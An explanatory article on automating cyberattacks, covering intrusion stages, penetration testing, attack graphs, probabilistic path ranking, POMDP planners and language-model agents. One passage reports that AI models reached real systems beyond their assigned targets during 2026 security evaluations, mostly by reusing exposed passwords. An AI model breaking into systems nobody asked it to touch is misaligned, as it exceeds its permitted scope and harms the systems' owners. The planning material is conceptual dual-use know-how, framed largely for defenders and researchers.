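# AI Automation of Cyberattacks and the Risk of Misuse

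## What does it mean to automate a cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter a computer system without permission, or to steal, alter or disable what it holds. Automating an attack means giving part of that work to software. Attackers have automated single tasks for decades, such as guessing passwords or scanning the internet for machines with a known flaw. Newer software can also work towards a goal over several steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Since 2023, much of this software has relied on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

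Breaking into a well-maintained network has usually taken skilled people a lot of time. The worry about misuse is that if software can supply the skill, more people can attempt break-ins, and those who already knew how can attempt them more often. How much skill the software supplies depends on which parts of an attack it can do.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions proceed in stages because the machine an attacker can reach from outside rarely holds what they want. For example, a hypothetical company has a public web server, a staff laptop, a file server and a database of customer records. The attacker wants the records, but the database accepts connections only from the web and file servers.

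Initial access is the attacker's first entry into the network. Suppose the attacker logs in to the laptop with a stolen staff password. That account gives access to its owner's email and little else. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, intruders can often get in and look around with ordinary permissions but need higher ones to achieve their goals. So the attacker next gains higher privileges, for instance by taking over an administrator's account on the laptop. The attacker then moves from one machine or account to another inside the network, which is called lateral movement. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to the non-profit organisation MITRE, notes that intruders may do this with legitimate passwords and the operating system's built-in tools, which can be harder to spot than their own software. The attacker reaches the database from the file server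 and copies the records out.

An attack path is a series of steps that leads an attacker from a starting point to a goal, such as from the laptop to the administrator account, then to the file server and the database. This small network may also contain another path, through the web server. An attack graph maps all the attack paths that a model of a network allows.

Every step on a path depends on some weakness. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. An exploit turns the weakness into an attack, and IEEE's *Exploit* describes it as code, data or a sequence of commands that takes advantage of a flaw. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about is called a zero-day.

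A misconfiguration is a badly chosen setting. If the company's file server lets every employee open a folder of old backups, the software may be working as its makers intended. NIST, the US standards institute, generally counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities, but one of its testing programmes reserves that word for software flaws, according to the NIST glossary entry *misconfiguration*. The distinction matters in practice because a vendor can fix a flaw once and send the patch to every customer, whereas each owner has to find and correct their own settings. The attacker who logged in to the laptop with a stolen password did not need an exploit.

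Security teams describe these moves with a shared vocabulary called ATT&CK, which MITRE maintains. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes its two main layers: tactics, the short-term goals behind an attacker's actions, and techniques, the means of achieving them. For example, logging in to a second machine with a stolen password is a technique for achieving the tactic "lateral movement". The entries come from observed attacks and include ordinary actions that intruders also take, such as checking a machine's network settings. The catalogue is not meant to list every software flaw, and it does not show which move would work next in a given network.

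MITRE first published ATT&CK in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, it had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Older sources often count 14 tactics because MITRE split "defense evasion" into two in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

### Penetration testing and dual use

Much of the software for automating attacks comes from people whose job is to prevent them. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre specifies in *CHECK penetration testing* that testers use the same tools and techniques an adversary might.

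NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery and attack form a loop, because a tester who gets into one machine learns more about the network and uses that to look for the next target. Most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would alone. The work is slow, takes expertise and can damage live systems. NIST suggests that, given the cost, an annual test may be enough, with cheaper scans in between. A network can change a lot in a year, so defenders also have reason to want testing automated.

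The same tools can be used for a security test or a crime, depending on whether the system's owner has given permission. That requirement does little to prevent misuse, as Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product, shows. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in July 2024 that criminals had used pirated copies since the mid-2010s, and that training guides and videos made for paying customers meant they needed little skill or money. The agency coordinated action against 690 instances of the software in 27 countries, and service providers and police took down 593 of them. Its maker, Fortra, later said that unauthorised copies had fallen by 80%, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Enforcement can therefore reduce misuse, though in this case it came roughly a decade after the piracy began.

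Researchers face the same difficulty when they publish. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) describes software that imitates an attacker so that organisations can test and train their defenders. The researchers released the planning software openly but withheld the sensitive attack actions.

### Doing the steps and choosing them

A tool can automate a step of an attack without automating the choice of steps. A password cracker tries millions of guesses without help, but a person decides whose password to attack and what to do with it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) counts Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing toolkit, among such tools because it executes what the tester selects and does not suggest the next step.

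A system can also automate some of the judgement and leave the labour to a person. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes PentestGPT, an early language-model system from 2023 that proposed a strategy and the next action but needed a person to type every command and copy the result back. For misuse, the judgement probably matters more, because ready-made tools for individual steps have long existed.

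Software can set the order of steps in four broad ways. *COHORT* (2026) sorts defensive programs into scripted, planning-based, reinforcement-learning and language-model types, and the same division fits attacking programs. To see the differences on the invented network, suppose the company has just closed the route through the file server.

A **fixed script** runs its steps in the order its author wrote them. If a step goes through a file server and the script can't get in, it fails there, and someone has to notice and rewrite it.

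A **planner** searches a model of the network for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The usual method goes back to STRIPS, a planning system from the early 1970s. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which hold afterwards. "Connect to the database" might require control of one of the two servers, and its effect would be access to the records. The planner chains actions until the effects of the last one include the goal. If the file server is closed, it can return the route through the web server, provided the model contains one. Some planners work out the whole sequence before anything runs, so they cannot respond to unexpected results, while others plan again as results come in. Both kinds can use only the actions and facts that someone has put into a form they can process.

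A **learned policy** is a rule, developed through trial and error, that assigns an action to each situation. In reinforcement learning, software makes a great many attempts in a simulated network and receives a reward when it gets closer to the goal. The resulting policy may have come to favor the web-server route simply because that route often led to rewards in training. *COHORT* notes that such policies are opaque and transfer badly from one environment to another.

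A **language-model agent** is a language model that uses tools repeatedly, reading each result before it chooses the next step. It doesn't need a person to describe the network in advance. If the file server refuses the connection, the agent can read the error message, check what else is reachable, and try the web server. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) contrasts agents, which revise their actions as observations change, with earlier tools, which ran predefined workflows until people updated them. Unlike a planner, which proposes only actions whose listed preconditions hold, a language model can propose an action that cannot work or misstate what it has found.

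The boundaries are loose in practice. He et al. list one system, CHECKMATE, where a classical planner picks the steps and a language model translates scan results into terms the planner can use.

### "End to end" and "without a human in the loop"

People often use these two phrases together to describe automated attacks, but the phrases have separate meanings. "End to end" means that the software handles the whole attack path, from finding out about the target and getting into the network to reaching the goal. Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers, doesn't do this. It chooses its own actions from a library of more than 1,700, guided by reward values that the user sets. But Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues point out that it covers only what happens after the initial compromise, so someone has to give it a foothold first.

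"Without a human in the loop" is about control. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues require that the software, given only a goal, gather the information it needs and cope with failed actions, with no human help and no predefined sequence. By this standard, a person who relays results, repairs a stuck program or picks between two routes is still in the loop. A system can be end to end and still have a human in the loop, as when an agent works through every stage but waits for approval before each command.

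Mayoral-Vilches applies a stricter standard. He considers a human to be in the loop if a person could veto the result at any point, even in a later review. His example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people for reporting flaws. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous, but their security team had checked its about 1,060 reports before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it. He therefore placed the leading systems of June 2025 at levels 3 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

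That is a reasonable warning to a company thinking of replacing its testers with such a tool, but it fits criminal use less well. Attackers have no platform policy to satisfy and no duty to filter out false reports. The scale also includes fixing the weaknesses found, which attackers have no reason to do. A system could therefore fall short of the top level for reasons that make no difference to its victims. It seems more useful to ask which tasks a person still has to do, and how much skill and time those tasks take.

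Developers of offensive systems already give them more autonomy than developers of defensive systems do. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive systems with 35 defensive ones. The offensive systems were mostly at level 3 of the survey's own autonomy scale and ran largely without human approval, while most defensive systems were at levels 0 to 2. Part of the gap may come from where the systems run. Most of the offensive systems that He and colleagues catalogue worked on laboratory targets or competition puzzles, where a mistake does little harm, whereas a defensive system that makes a mistake can cut off its own organisation.

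### A short history

Vulnerability scanners came first. SATAN, released in 1995, let administrators check machines across a network for known weaknesses, and commercial scanners followed. A scanner reports that a weakness may be present but does not exploit it. In the 2000s companies began selling toolkits that also ran exploits, and researchers at one of them, Core Security, worked on an AI planner to choose the sequence. By about 2010 the company had put such a planner into a commercial product.

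MITRE's researchers described Caldera in 2016. Like the earlier planners, it used the preconditions and effects of actions to plan, but it could also respond to unexpected results while it ran. That August, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems found flaws in programs written for the contest, patched their own copies and attacked their opponents' copies, without human help during play. This was a kind of full autonomy, but the setting was artificial. The systems had no company network to explore and did not have to find a path from one machine to another.

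Security vendors began discussing automation in about 2017. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) predicted that a handful of highly skilled people running automated tools would replace large teams of testers. The tools then still relied mostly on rules and models that experts had built by hand.

After PentestGPT, developers gave language models direct access to scanners and command lines, so a person no longer had to relay the results. They then divided the work among several cooperating agents. In 2025, they began training models on attack tasks whose success a computer can check. He et al. count 2 papers in this field for 2023, 37 for 2025, and 29 for the first half of 2026.

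### Misuse, and attacks that nobody asked for

All of this assumes that a person wants the attack to happen. In misuse, someone picks a victim or a purpose and directs software towards it, even if the software then chooses every step. An agent can also break into a system without being asked, either as a way to finish some other task or because it strays beyond the targets it was given. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

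An AI agent needs much the same technical abilities to carry out an attack someone requested as to break into a system unasked, but the remedies differ. When someone misuses an agent, its developer can try to recognise and refuse harmful requests, and the police can look for the person who made them. When an agent breaks in unasked, the original request may be innocent, so prevention depends on how the agent behaves and what its operators allow it to access.

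## How does a program find a path through a known network?

An attack program has to choose a route through the network. In the simplest case, it starts with a complete description of that network, including which machines can connect to each other and what weaknesses each one has. Finding a path is then a search problem, much like finding a route on a road map. Researchers worked out most of the method between 1998 and 2006, mainly to help defenders, who can get such a description more easily than attackers can.

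### From attack trees to attack graphs

An older way to set out an attack is to draw an attack tree, which has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into conditions that would bring it about, then breaks those down in turn. Some branches are alternatives, and others are all needed together. To read a company's customer records, for example, an intruder might take over the database or find an old backup. Taking over the database might need both a password and a machine allowed to connect to it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier helped popularize the notation with a 1999 article. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of such diagrams, explain that they divide a complex scenario into simple actions that people can understand and quantify.

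Engineers had long used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to trace how equipment fails. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) argued that fault trees suit networks badly because they cannot represent loops. An intruder may, for example, go from one machine to two others and then return to the first with higher privileges. The paper also criticized scanners such as SATAN, which did not show how an attacker could combine the weaknesses the scanners found.

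Swiler and Phillips proposed an attack graph, in which nodes represent stages of an attack and each directed link represents a single action that leads from one stage to the next. The program builds the graph from a library of generic attack steps with their conditions, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. It can start at the goal and find every step in the library that would achieve it. It then works out what the attacker would need before each of those steps, and continues backwards until it reaches something the attacker already has. The resulting chain may combine known steps into an attack that nobody has described before. The system was still mostly a design, and they acknowledged that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

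Sheyner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave a formal definition of an attack graph in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. The definition has four parts: a set of states S, a relation τ listing which states can follow which in one step, a set of initial states, and a set of success states in which the attacker has reached the goal. An attack is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and ends in a success state, where τ allows every step.

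### Whole states or single facts

The definition doesn't specify how much information each node should hold, and that choice largely determines how big a network the program can handle. In an invented network with six nodes, the attacker begins at an outside starting point and can try to take over a server or a workstation. The server leads to a file store, and the workstation leads to both the file store and an administrator account. The file store leads to the administrator account and to a database, which is the attacker's goal. The administrator account also leads to the database.

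In one kind of graph, each node is a state of the whole network and records everything the attacker controls at that moment. The attacker either controls or doesn't control each of the five things beyond the starting point, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Only twenty can occur, because the attacker can't reach the file store, for example, without first taking the server or the workstation. Twenty is manageable, but a network of 100 machines has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Many paths through such a graph are also near-duplicates, because taking the server and then the workstation counts as a different path from taking them in the reverse order, even when the order makes no difference.

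The other kind of graph gives each single fact its own node, such as "the attacker controls the server". *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) also gives each step a node and links it to its preconditions. The paper describes a graph of facts as showing why an attack can happen, whereas a graph of whole states shows how. A step needs all of its preconditions, but a fact needs only one step that produces it. So the attacker controls the file store if the step from either the server or the workstation succeeds. The step from the server requires that the attacker controls the server, that the network lets the server connect to the file store, and that the file store has a usable weakness.

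Sheyner and colleagues used states of the whole network and built their tool on a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever violate a stated rule, such as "the intruder never gains full control of machine 2". If it can, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in a violation. Jha, Sheyner and Wing point out that, for the intruder, this sequence is a successful attack. An ordinary checker stops after one counterexample, so the group modified theirs to return all of them. They proved that the resulting graph contains every attack the model allows and no states irrelevant to the intruder's goal.

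That guarantee took a lot of computing time. In the example that Longstaff and Wing reprinted, the tool took about 5 seconds on a network with two target machines. The researchers then added two machines, four more kinds of attack step and several weaknesses. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links, and took two hours to build. Model checking accounted for only five minutes of this, so better code for building the graph would have helped, but probably not enough, because when Ou and colleagues tried the same tool on 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each, the graph had 10 million links.

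### The assumption that made large graphs possible

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik avoided this problem in 2002 by assuming that no step an attacker takes can undo an earlier gain or make another step impossible. Once the attacker controls the server, for example, no later step takes that control away. Under this assumption, called monotonicity, the program doesn't have to record the order in which steps happened.

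The program can then start with the facts that are true at the start, add every fact that follows from them, and repeat until nothing new appears. On the invented network, the first round adds the server and the workstation, the second adds the file store and the administrator account, and the third adds the database. The search finishes in a reasonable time because each fact is added only once and, as a network grows, the number of possible facts increases much more slowly than the number of possible states.

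Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) turned this into *MulVAL*, a practical tool for network administrators. MulVAL stores facts and rules in Datalog, a logic language. Scanners supply facts about each machine and its known flaws, and a firewall management tool can supply the list of permitted connections. The rules describe how an attacker makes progress in general. For example, one rule is that an attacker who controls a first machine can reach a second if the network lets the first connect to the second. When a vendor announces a new flaw, MulVAL usually needs a new fact but no new rule, whereas several earlier tools required people to enter the details of each attack by hand.

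The researchers tried MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. The scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one could let in an outsider, and the administrators patched it. The other three were in the core of the operating system, and patching them would have required a reboot. The administrators could leave these because only someone who already had access to a workstation could exploit them, and they trusted all their users. This is a useful way to set priorities, but it fails if someone steals a user's password, which is how the attacker got into the hypothetical company's laptop.

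Lippmann and Ingols (2005) point out in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* that the monotonicity assumption excludes attacks that disable a service, since these may remove something a later step needs. Ou and colleagues reply that most attacks are still caused by how the network is configured, so a model that ignores the low-level details can treat them as monotonic. That seems a fair defence if the question is whether a path exists, but it is a weaker one if someone intends to carry the path out, since a step that crashes the file store might end the attack.

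### How far the method scales

When Lippmann and Ingols reviewed the field in March 2005, no published system had analysed more than 20 machines. They thought large organisations would want graphs for 10,000 to 100,000 machines. MulVAL appeared that August. In the published results below, N is the number of machines.

| Work | What a node records | Growth | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheyner and colleagues (2002) | Whole state | Exponential in the worst case | 4 target machines, 2 hours |
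| Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) | Single fact | At most N⁶ | 3 machines, worked by hand |
| Ou and colleagues (2005) | Single fact | Polynomial | 2,000 simulated machines, 15.8 seconds |
| Ou and colleagues (2006) | Single fact | Size N², time between N² and N³ | 1,000 simulated machines, all connected to each other |

Doubling the number of machines multiplies the work by 4 under N² growth and by 64 under N⁶ growth. Ou, Boyer and McQueen derived the N⁶ figure from the earlier paper's formula as an upper limit, and they call it very conservative. Their own figure is N² because MulVAL's most demanding rule considers every pair of machines. The measurements for the 2005 version fit this well. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 machines raised the time from 3.85 to 15.8 seconds, roughly a factor of four. These were simulated networks of similar machines, so the measurements tested the speed of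 the reasoning, not whether its conclusions were right.

Other researchers reduce the work further. In *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, Ammann, Pamula and colleagues track only good paths instead of all paths. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) introduces a type of graph that grows almost in proportion to the size of a typical network.

A compact graph can contain an enormous number of paths. An earlier version of MulVAL listed each path separately, and the number of paths exploded on a real network of only 20 machines. A program therefore needs a way to find the best path in a large graph without listing every path.

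### Ranking the paths

Suppose each link in the invented network has a known probability of success, and success on one link does not affect the chances of another. The probability that a whole path succeeds is then the product of the probabilities of its links. The last column below gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability.

| Link | Chance of success | Length (−ln) |
|---|---:|---:|
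| Start to server | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Start to workstation | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Server to file store | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Workstation to file store | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Workstation to administrator account | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| File store to administrator account | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Administrator account to database | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| File store to database | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Five paths reach the database.

| Path from the start | Probability | Total length |
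|---|---:|---:|
| Server, file store, administrator account, database | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Workstation, administrator account, database | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 2.34 |
| Workstation, file store, administrator account, database | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Server, file store, database | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 3.10 |
| Workstation, file store, database | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 3.91 |

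The logarithms are needed because standard route-finding methods add distances, whereas probabilities have to be multiplied. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Changing the sign makes a likely step short and an unlikely step long, so the path with the highest probability is the shortest one. The conversion works because a probability is never greater than 1, so no link has a negative length. Swiler and Phillips used it in 1998.

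Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, repeatedly extends the shortest route it has found but not yet extended. From the start, the server is 0.69 away and the workstation 0.92. The algorithm continues from the server and reaches the file store at 0.80. The file store is still closer than the workstation, so the algorithm continues from there, reaching the administrator account at 1.49 and the database at 3.10. Next it tries the workstation, but discards its routes to the file store and the administrator account because it has already found shorter ones. Finally, it reaches the database from the administrator account at 1.71, which replaces the direct route from the file store at 3.10. The algorithm has found the best path without listing all five, which saves little work here but a great deal on a network with millions of paths.

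The best path has four steps, but three other paths have only three steps each. If the program had looked for the fewest steps, it would have picked one of those three, whose chances of success range from roughly half to a ninth of the best path's. Lippmann and Ingols note that one of the algorithms from 2002 looks for the path with the fewest steps. That is a sensible choice when no probabilities are available.

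A step may also need two things that the attacker must gain separately, such as access to two different accounts. The links leading to that step then don't form a single path that can be added up. Swiler and Phillips suggested treating the two gains as one combined event, which they thought would be practical because few attacks need many accounts at once.

The attacker's chance of success can be higher than the probability of the best path. If the attacker can try each link once and switch routes after a failure, the chance of reaching the database in this example is about 0.32. Adding the five path probabilities gives 0.42, which is too high because the paths share links. A defender who looked only at the best path would estimate the risk at 0.18, a little over half the true figure.

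### What if the probabilities are wrong?

Few people know the chance that a given step will succeed. Swiler and Phillips suggested estimating it by asking experts, studying past incidents and running experiments. In their example, they estimated a 0.9 chance that a person would open and run an email attachment. They thought such estimates would almost certainly be too inexact to justify looking only at the shortest path.

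In the invented network, if the chance of getting from the workstation to the administrator account were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the second path would rise from 0.096 to 0.192 and overtake the first. An error of that size seems quite possible when the number began as an estimate. Swiler and Phillips therefore preferred to compute all the paths that come close to the best. A program that kept every path at least half as likely as the best one would keep the first two here, and both use the link from the administrator account to the database. Finding links that many good paths share can help a defender choose what to remove.

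The steps may also not be independent, even if each probability is correct. Suppose the step from the start to the server and the step from the file store to the administrator account both work only if the same patch is missing, and there is a 0.5 chance that the company has failed to install it. The two steps then succeed or fail together, so the first path's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, double the original figure. Such dependencies are probably common, because companies tend to install the same software on many machines and manage it in the same way. Lippmann and Ingols call independence an unlikely assumption in their review of one tool that relied on it.

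### What if the defender reacts?

Defenders monitor their networks and may respond during an attack, which the ranking so far ignores. If each step has a 0.5 chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, the four-step path's chance of success falls from 0.18 to about 0.011, while that of the three-step path through the workstation falls from 0.096 to 0.012. The shorter path is now slightly better because it gives the defender fewer chances to notice the attack.

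Sheyner and colleagues gave each kind of step in their model a probability of detection and calculated the attacker's best strategy for reaching the goal unnoticed. That strategy succeeded with probability 0.2. Monitoring the connection between the two target machines reduced this to 0.025, while monitoring only the final target reduced it to 0.16. The exact figures mean little because they chose the detection probabilities arbitrarily, but the method lets a defender compare two places to put a monitor before paying for either.

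In this model, an alarm counts as a failure for the attacker, but the defender does not respond to it. A real defender might reset a stolen password or disconnect the file store. The attacker would then lose access they had already gained, which the monotonicity assumption rules out, and the calculated path might no longer exist. The program can search again, but only if it has information about what changed.

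### Who has the map?

Even a defender, who owns the network, may struggle to describe it completely. To find out which machines can reach each other, a program has to account for firewalls, which may contain hundreds or thousands of rules. According to Lippmann and Ingols, a scan from one address tests only a few of those rules, so it can miss many possible connections. Working out the preconditions and effects of a single vulnerability could also take a person from ten minutes to two hours. A chapter published by InformIT describes Topological Vulnerability Analysis, a tool that grew out of the 2002 work on monotonicity, as mapping all possible paths through a network, but the tool can do this only if the scan data are complete.

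If a fact is missing, the program misses every path that depends on it. Lippmann and Ingols give an example from the same tool. Its analysis suggested that removing a file-copying program from a server would protect another machine, but the attacker had many other ways to copy files that the model did not include. Lippmann and Ingols recommend assuming the worst wherever details are unknown. This favors false alarms over missed paths, and people can then check the few weaknesses that appear critical.

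Undiscovered flaws are harder to deal with because no scan can find them. Ou and colleagues' MulVAL can treat one program on the network as having an unknown flaw, check whether an attacker could then reach anything important, and repeat this for each program in turn. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, this took 12 seconds with one hypothetical flaw and 273 seconds with every pair of flaws. A defender can thus test whether the network would withstand a zero-day without knowing what the flaw is.

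Most of the difficulty for an outside attacker is getting the map. A criminal can run a shortest-path search as easily as an administrator can, but usually has no list of the machines, firewall rules or accounts. Swiler and Phillips warned that the network description and the library of attack steps would be valuable to an attacker who obtained them, and hoped that administrators would protect the data. An attacker without this data has to discover the network while moving through it, and so needs a way to plan with only part of the map.

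## How does a planner act when it cannot see the whole network?

An outside intruder has to discover the network during the attack and cope with actions that fail, for instance because the target runs a different version of a program than expected. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) adds that tools can return misleading results and that an attempt can leave a machine unresponsive. A planner in this position has to decide what to find out as well as where to move in the network.

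*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015), a survey of automated attack planning, sorts planners by what they treat as uncertain. Classical planners assume a complete map of the network and actions that always work. A second group allows actions to fail, and a third treats the state of the network as unknown. The survey also sorts planners by how much one action can affect another. In the simplest models, an action only takes the attacker from one machine to the next, while in the most general ones, it can destroy something that a later action needs.

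### Classical planning

Classical planners, like STRIPS, start from a known initial state and chain actions by their preconditions and effects until they reach the goal. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013; first presented in 2010) connected such a planner to Core Security's penetration-testing tool. A converter translated the tool's network records and exploit library into a standard planning language. The planner returned a sequence of actions, which the tool carried out, whereas earlier work on attack graphs had stopped at analysis.

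The tool had almost 300 exploits that worked over a network. Each needed a separate action for every operating system it could attack, so the planner chose among about 1,800 actions and looked for the plan with the shortest total running time. The planner took only 25 seconds to plan an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines because it explored the promising parts of the attack graph without building the whole graph.

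Hoffmann points out that the published model is simpler than it looks. Every exploit leads from one controlled machine to another, so the best plan for reaching a single target is the shortest path through the network. The company used a general planner mainly because existing software was easy to adopt and extend.

The planner needed all its information in advance, and a plan reached the goal only if every action succeeded. The tool therefore scanned the network extensively before planning. The 2012 paper *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) argues that this takes time and creates a lot of network traffic. Scans are also imperfect, so the planner had to work from whichever configuration seemed most likely. An intruder who scans heavily also risks being noticed by the defender.

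### When actions can fail

A planner can allow for failure by giving each action a probability of success. Its problem then becomes a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The solution is a policy that specifies an action for every state, so the attacker still has instructions after a failed step. Hoffmann notes that Core Security already collected the necessary figures by recording how often each exploit worked on machines of a given type.

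However, the model treats repeated attempts at the same exploit as independent. If an exploit succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In reality, a machine that lacks the flaw will usually withstand the tenth attempt as easily as the first. Hoffmann suggests allowing each exploit only once per machine. This prevents the attacker from succeeding through repetition, but the planner still can't use a failure to judge whether similar exploits will work.

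### When the network is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) represents uncertainty as a gap in the attacker's knowledge. A machine either has a particular flaw or doesn't, but the attacker doesn't know which. The table lists the parts of a POMDP for an attack on one hypothetical machine.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States | Ways the world might be | The machine is weak, sound or under the attacker's control |
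| Actions | What the attacker can do | Check the machine, attempt to take it over, or give up |
| Observations | What the attacker can see after an action | The check reports "weak" or "sound" |
| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | Chance that action a turns state s into s′ | An attempt always works on a weak machine and never on a sound one |
| Observation probabilities, O(s′, a, o) | Chance of seeing o after action a leads to s′ | The check is right 95% of the time |
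| Rewards | The value of a result minus the cost of the action | Control is worth 10 and an attempt costs 4 |
| Initial belief, b | Probability of each state at the start | 0.3 weak, 0.7 sound |

The attacker never sees the state directly and has to act on the belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation, the planner calculates a new belief b′ with Bayes' rule:

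b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o)

The sum runs over every state s that might have held before the action. Pr(o) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the check reports "weak". The probability that the machine is weak and the check reports "weak" is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The probability that the machine is sound and the check reports "weak" by mistake is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Pr(o) is the sum of the two, 0.32, so the belief that the machine is weak rises from 0.3 to 0.285 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.89.

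Failed attempts also change the planner's belief about the network. Sarraute and colleagues give the example of two exploits that both fail if a certain protective feature is on. A success adds 100 to the planner's score, and each attempt subtracts 10. At first, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it has an expected value of 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If the first exploit fails, the protective feature is probably on, and the second exploit's chance drops to about 5%. Its expected value is then −5, so the planner looks for another way in.

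### When does it pay to look first?

A POMDP planner can treat a scan as one more action, with a penalty and a possible benefit. With the figures in the table, a blind attempt is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so an attacker who can't check whether the machine is weak should leave it alone. Suppose a perfect check carries a penalty of 1. The attacker always checks but makes the attempt only if the machine is weak, so the plan is worth 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 0.8, which makes the target worthwhile even though the machine is no weaker than before.

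Whether to check depends on the belief.

| Belief that the machine is weak | Attempt blindly | Check first | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.4 | Leave it alone |
| 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.8 | Check first |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 | Attempt blindly |

Checking is the best choice when the attacker's belief that a machine is vulnerable lies between about 0.17 and 0.75. Below that range the machine is probably not vulnerable, and above it the attacker is confident enough to skip the check. A planner that scans everything in advance runs many checks outside this range.

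Checks are rarely perfect. At a belief of 0.3, the plan's value is 0.8 with a perfect check, 0.57 with one that is right 95% of the time, and −0.12 with one that is right 80% of the time. The plan breaks even at about 83% accuracy. Defenders can therefore discourage an attack by making checks less reliable, for instance with decoys, even without fixing any vulnerabilities.

### Splitting the problem

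The main difficulty with POMDPs is their size. In Sarraute and colleagues' example, a single machine with two programs and one protective feature needs 20 states. Ten machines with 20 states each would have 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 trillion, and the planner's belief has to assign a probability to each one.

The researchers therefore solved a separate POMDP for each machine and combined the answers. Their method divides the network into groups of machines that can all connect to one another, with firewalls between many of the groups, and works backwards from the far end of the network. If every route to a database passes through one group, the method first calculates the value of attacking beyond that group, then adds it to the reward for breaking into the group. Where several groups offer different routes, it compares them and counts each reward only once. Within a group, it chooses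 which machine to attack first, because from there the attacker can reach the others without crossing the firewall again. These shortcuts may underestimate an attack's value but don't overestimate it.

The researchers compared this method with a single POMDP for the whole network, on networks of up to six machines. Across these networks, the combined plans were worth 1.96% less on average and 14.1% less in the worst case. The average loss grew to 4.37% at six machines. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the method always finished in under 37 seconds, but nobody could solve the single POMDP at that size, so the loss there is unknown. Hoffmann's survey later described models of more than one machine as infeasible. He presumably meant infeasible for practical use, since the earlier comparison had gone up to six.

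The method also assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout and firewall rules, and is unsure only about the software on each machine. This assumption suits a company that tests its own network every month. To get the initial belief, the researchers started from the results of the last test and estimated how likely each program was to have changed since. An intruder has no such results. Hoffmann considered it an open question how to obtain a realistic initial belief. A planner that starts with a bad one may skip a check it needed or abandon a target it could have taken.

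### Learning by trial and error

With reinforcement learning, the software learns from its own attempts in a simulated network, so nobody has to specify in advance how likely each action is to work.

In his thesis, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz (2019) tried three versions of Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow from each action in each state. After every action, it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state. Each simulated network had 16 machines, two of which held valuable data, and the software had two minutes to train on each network.

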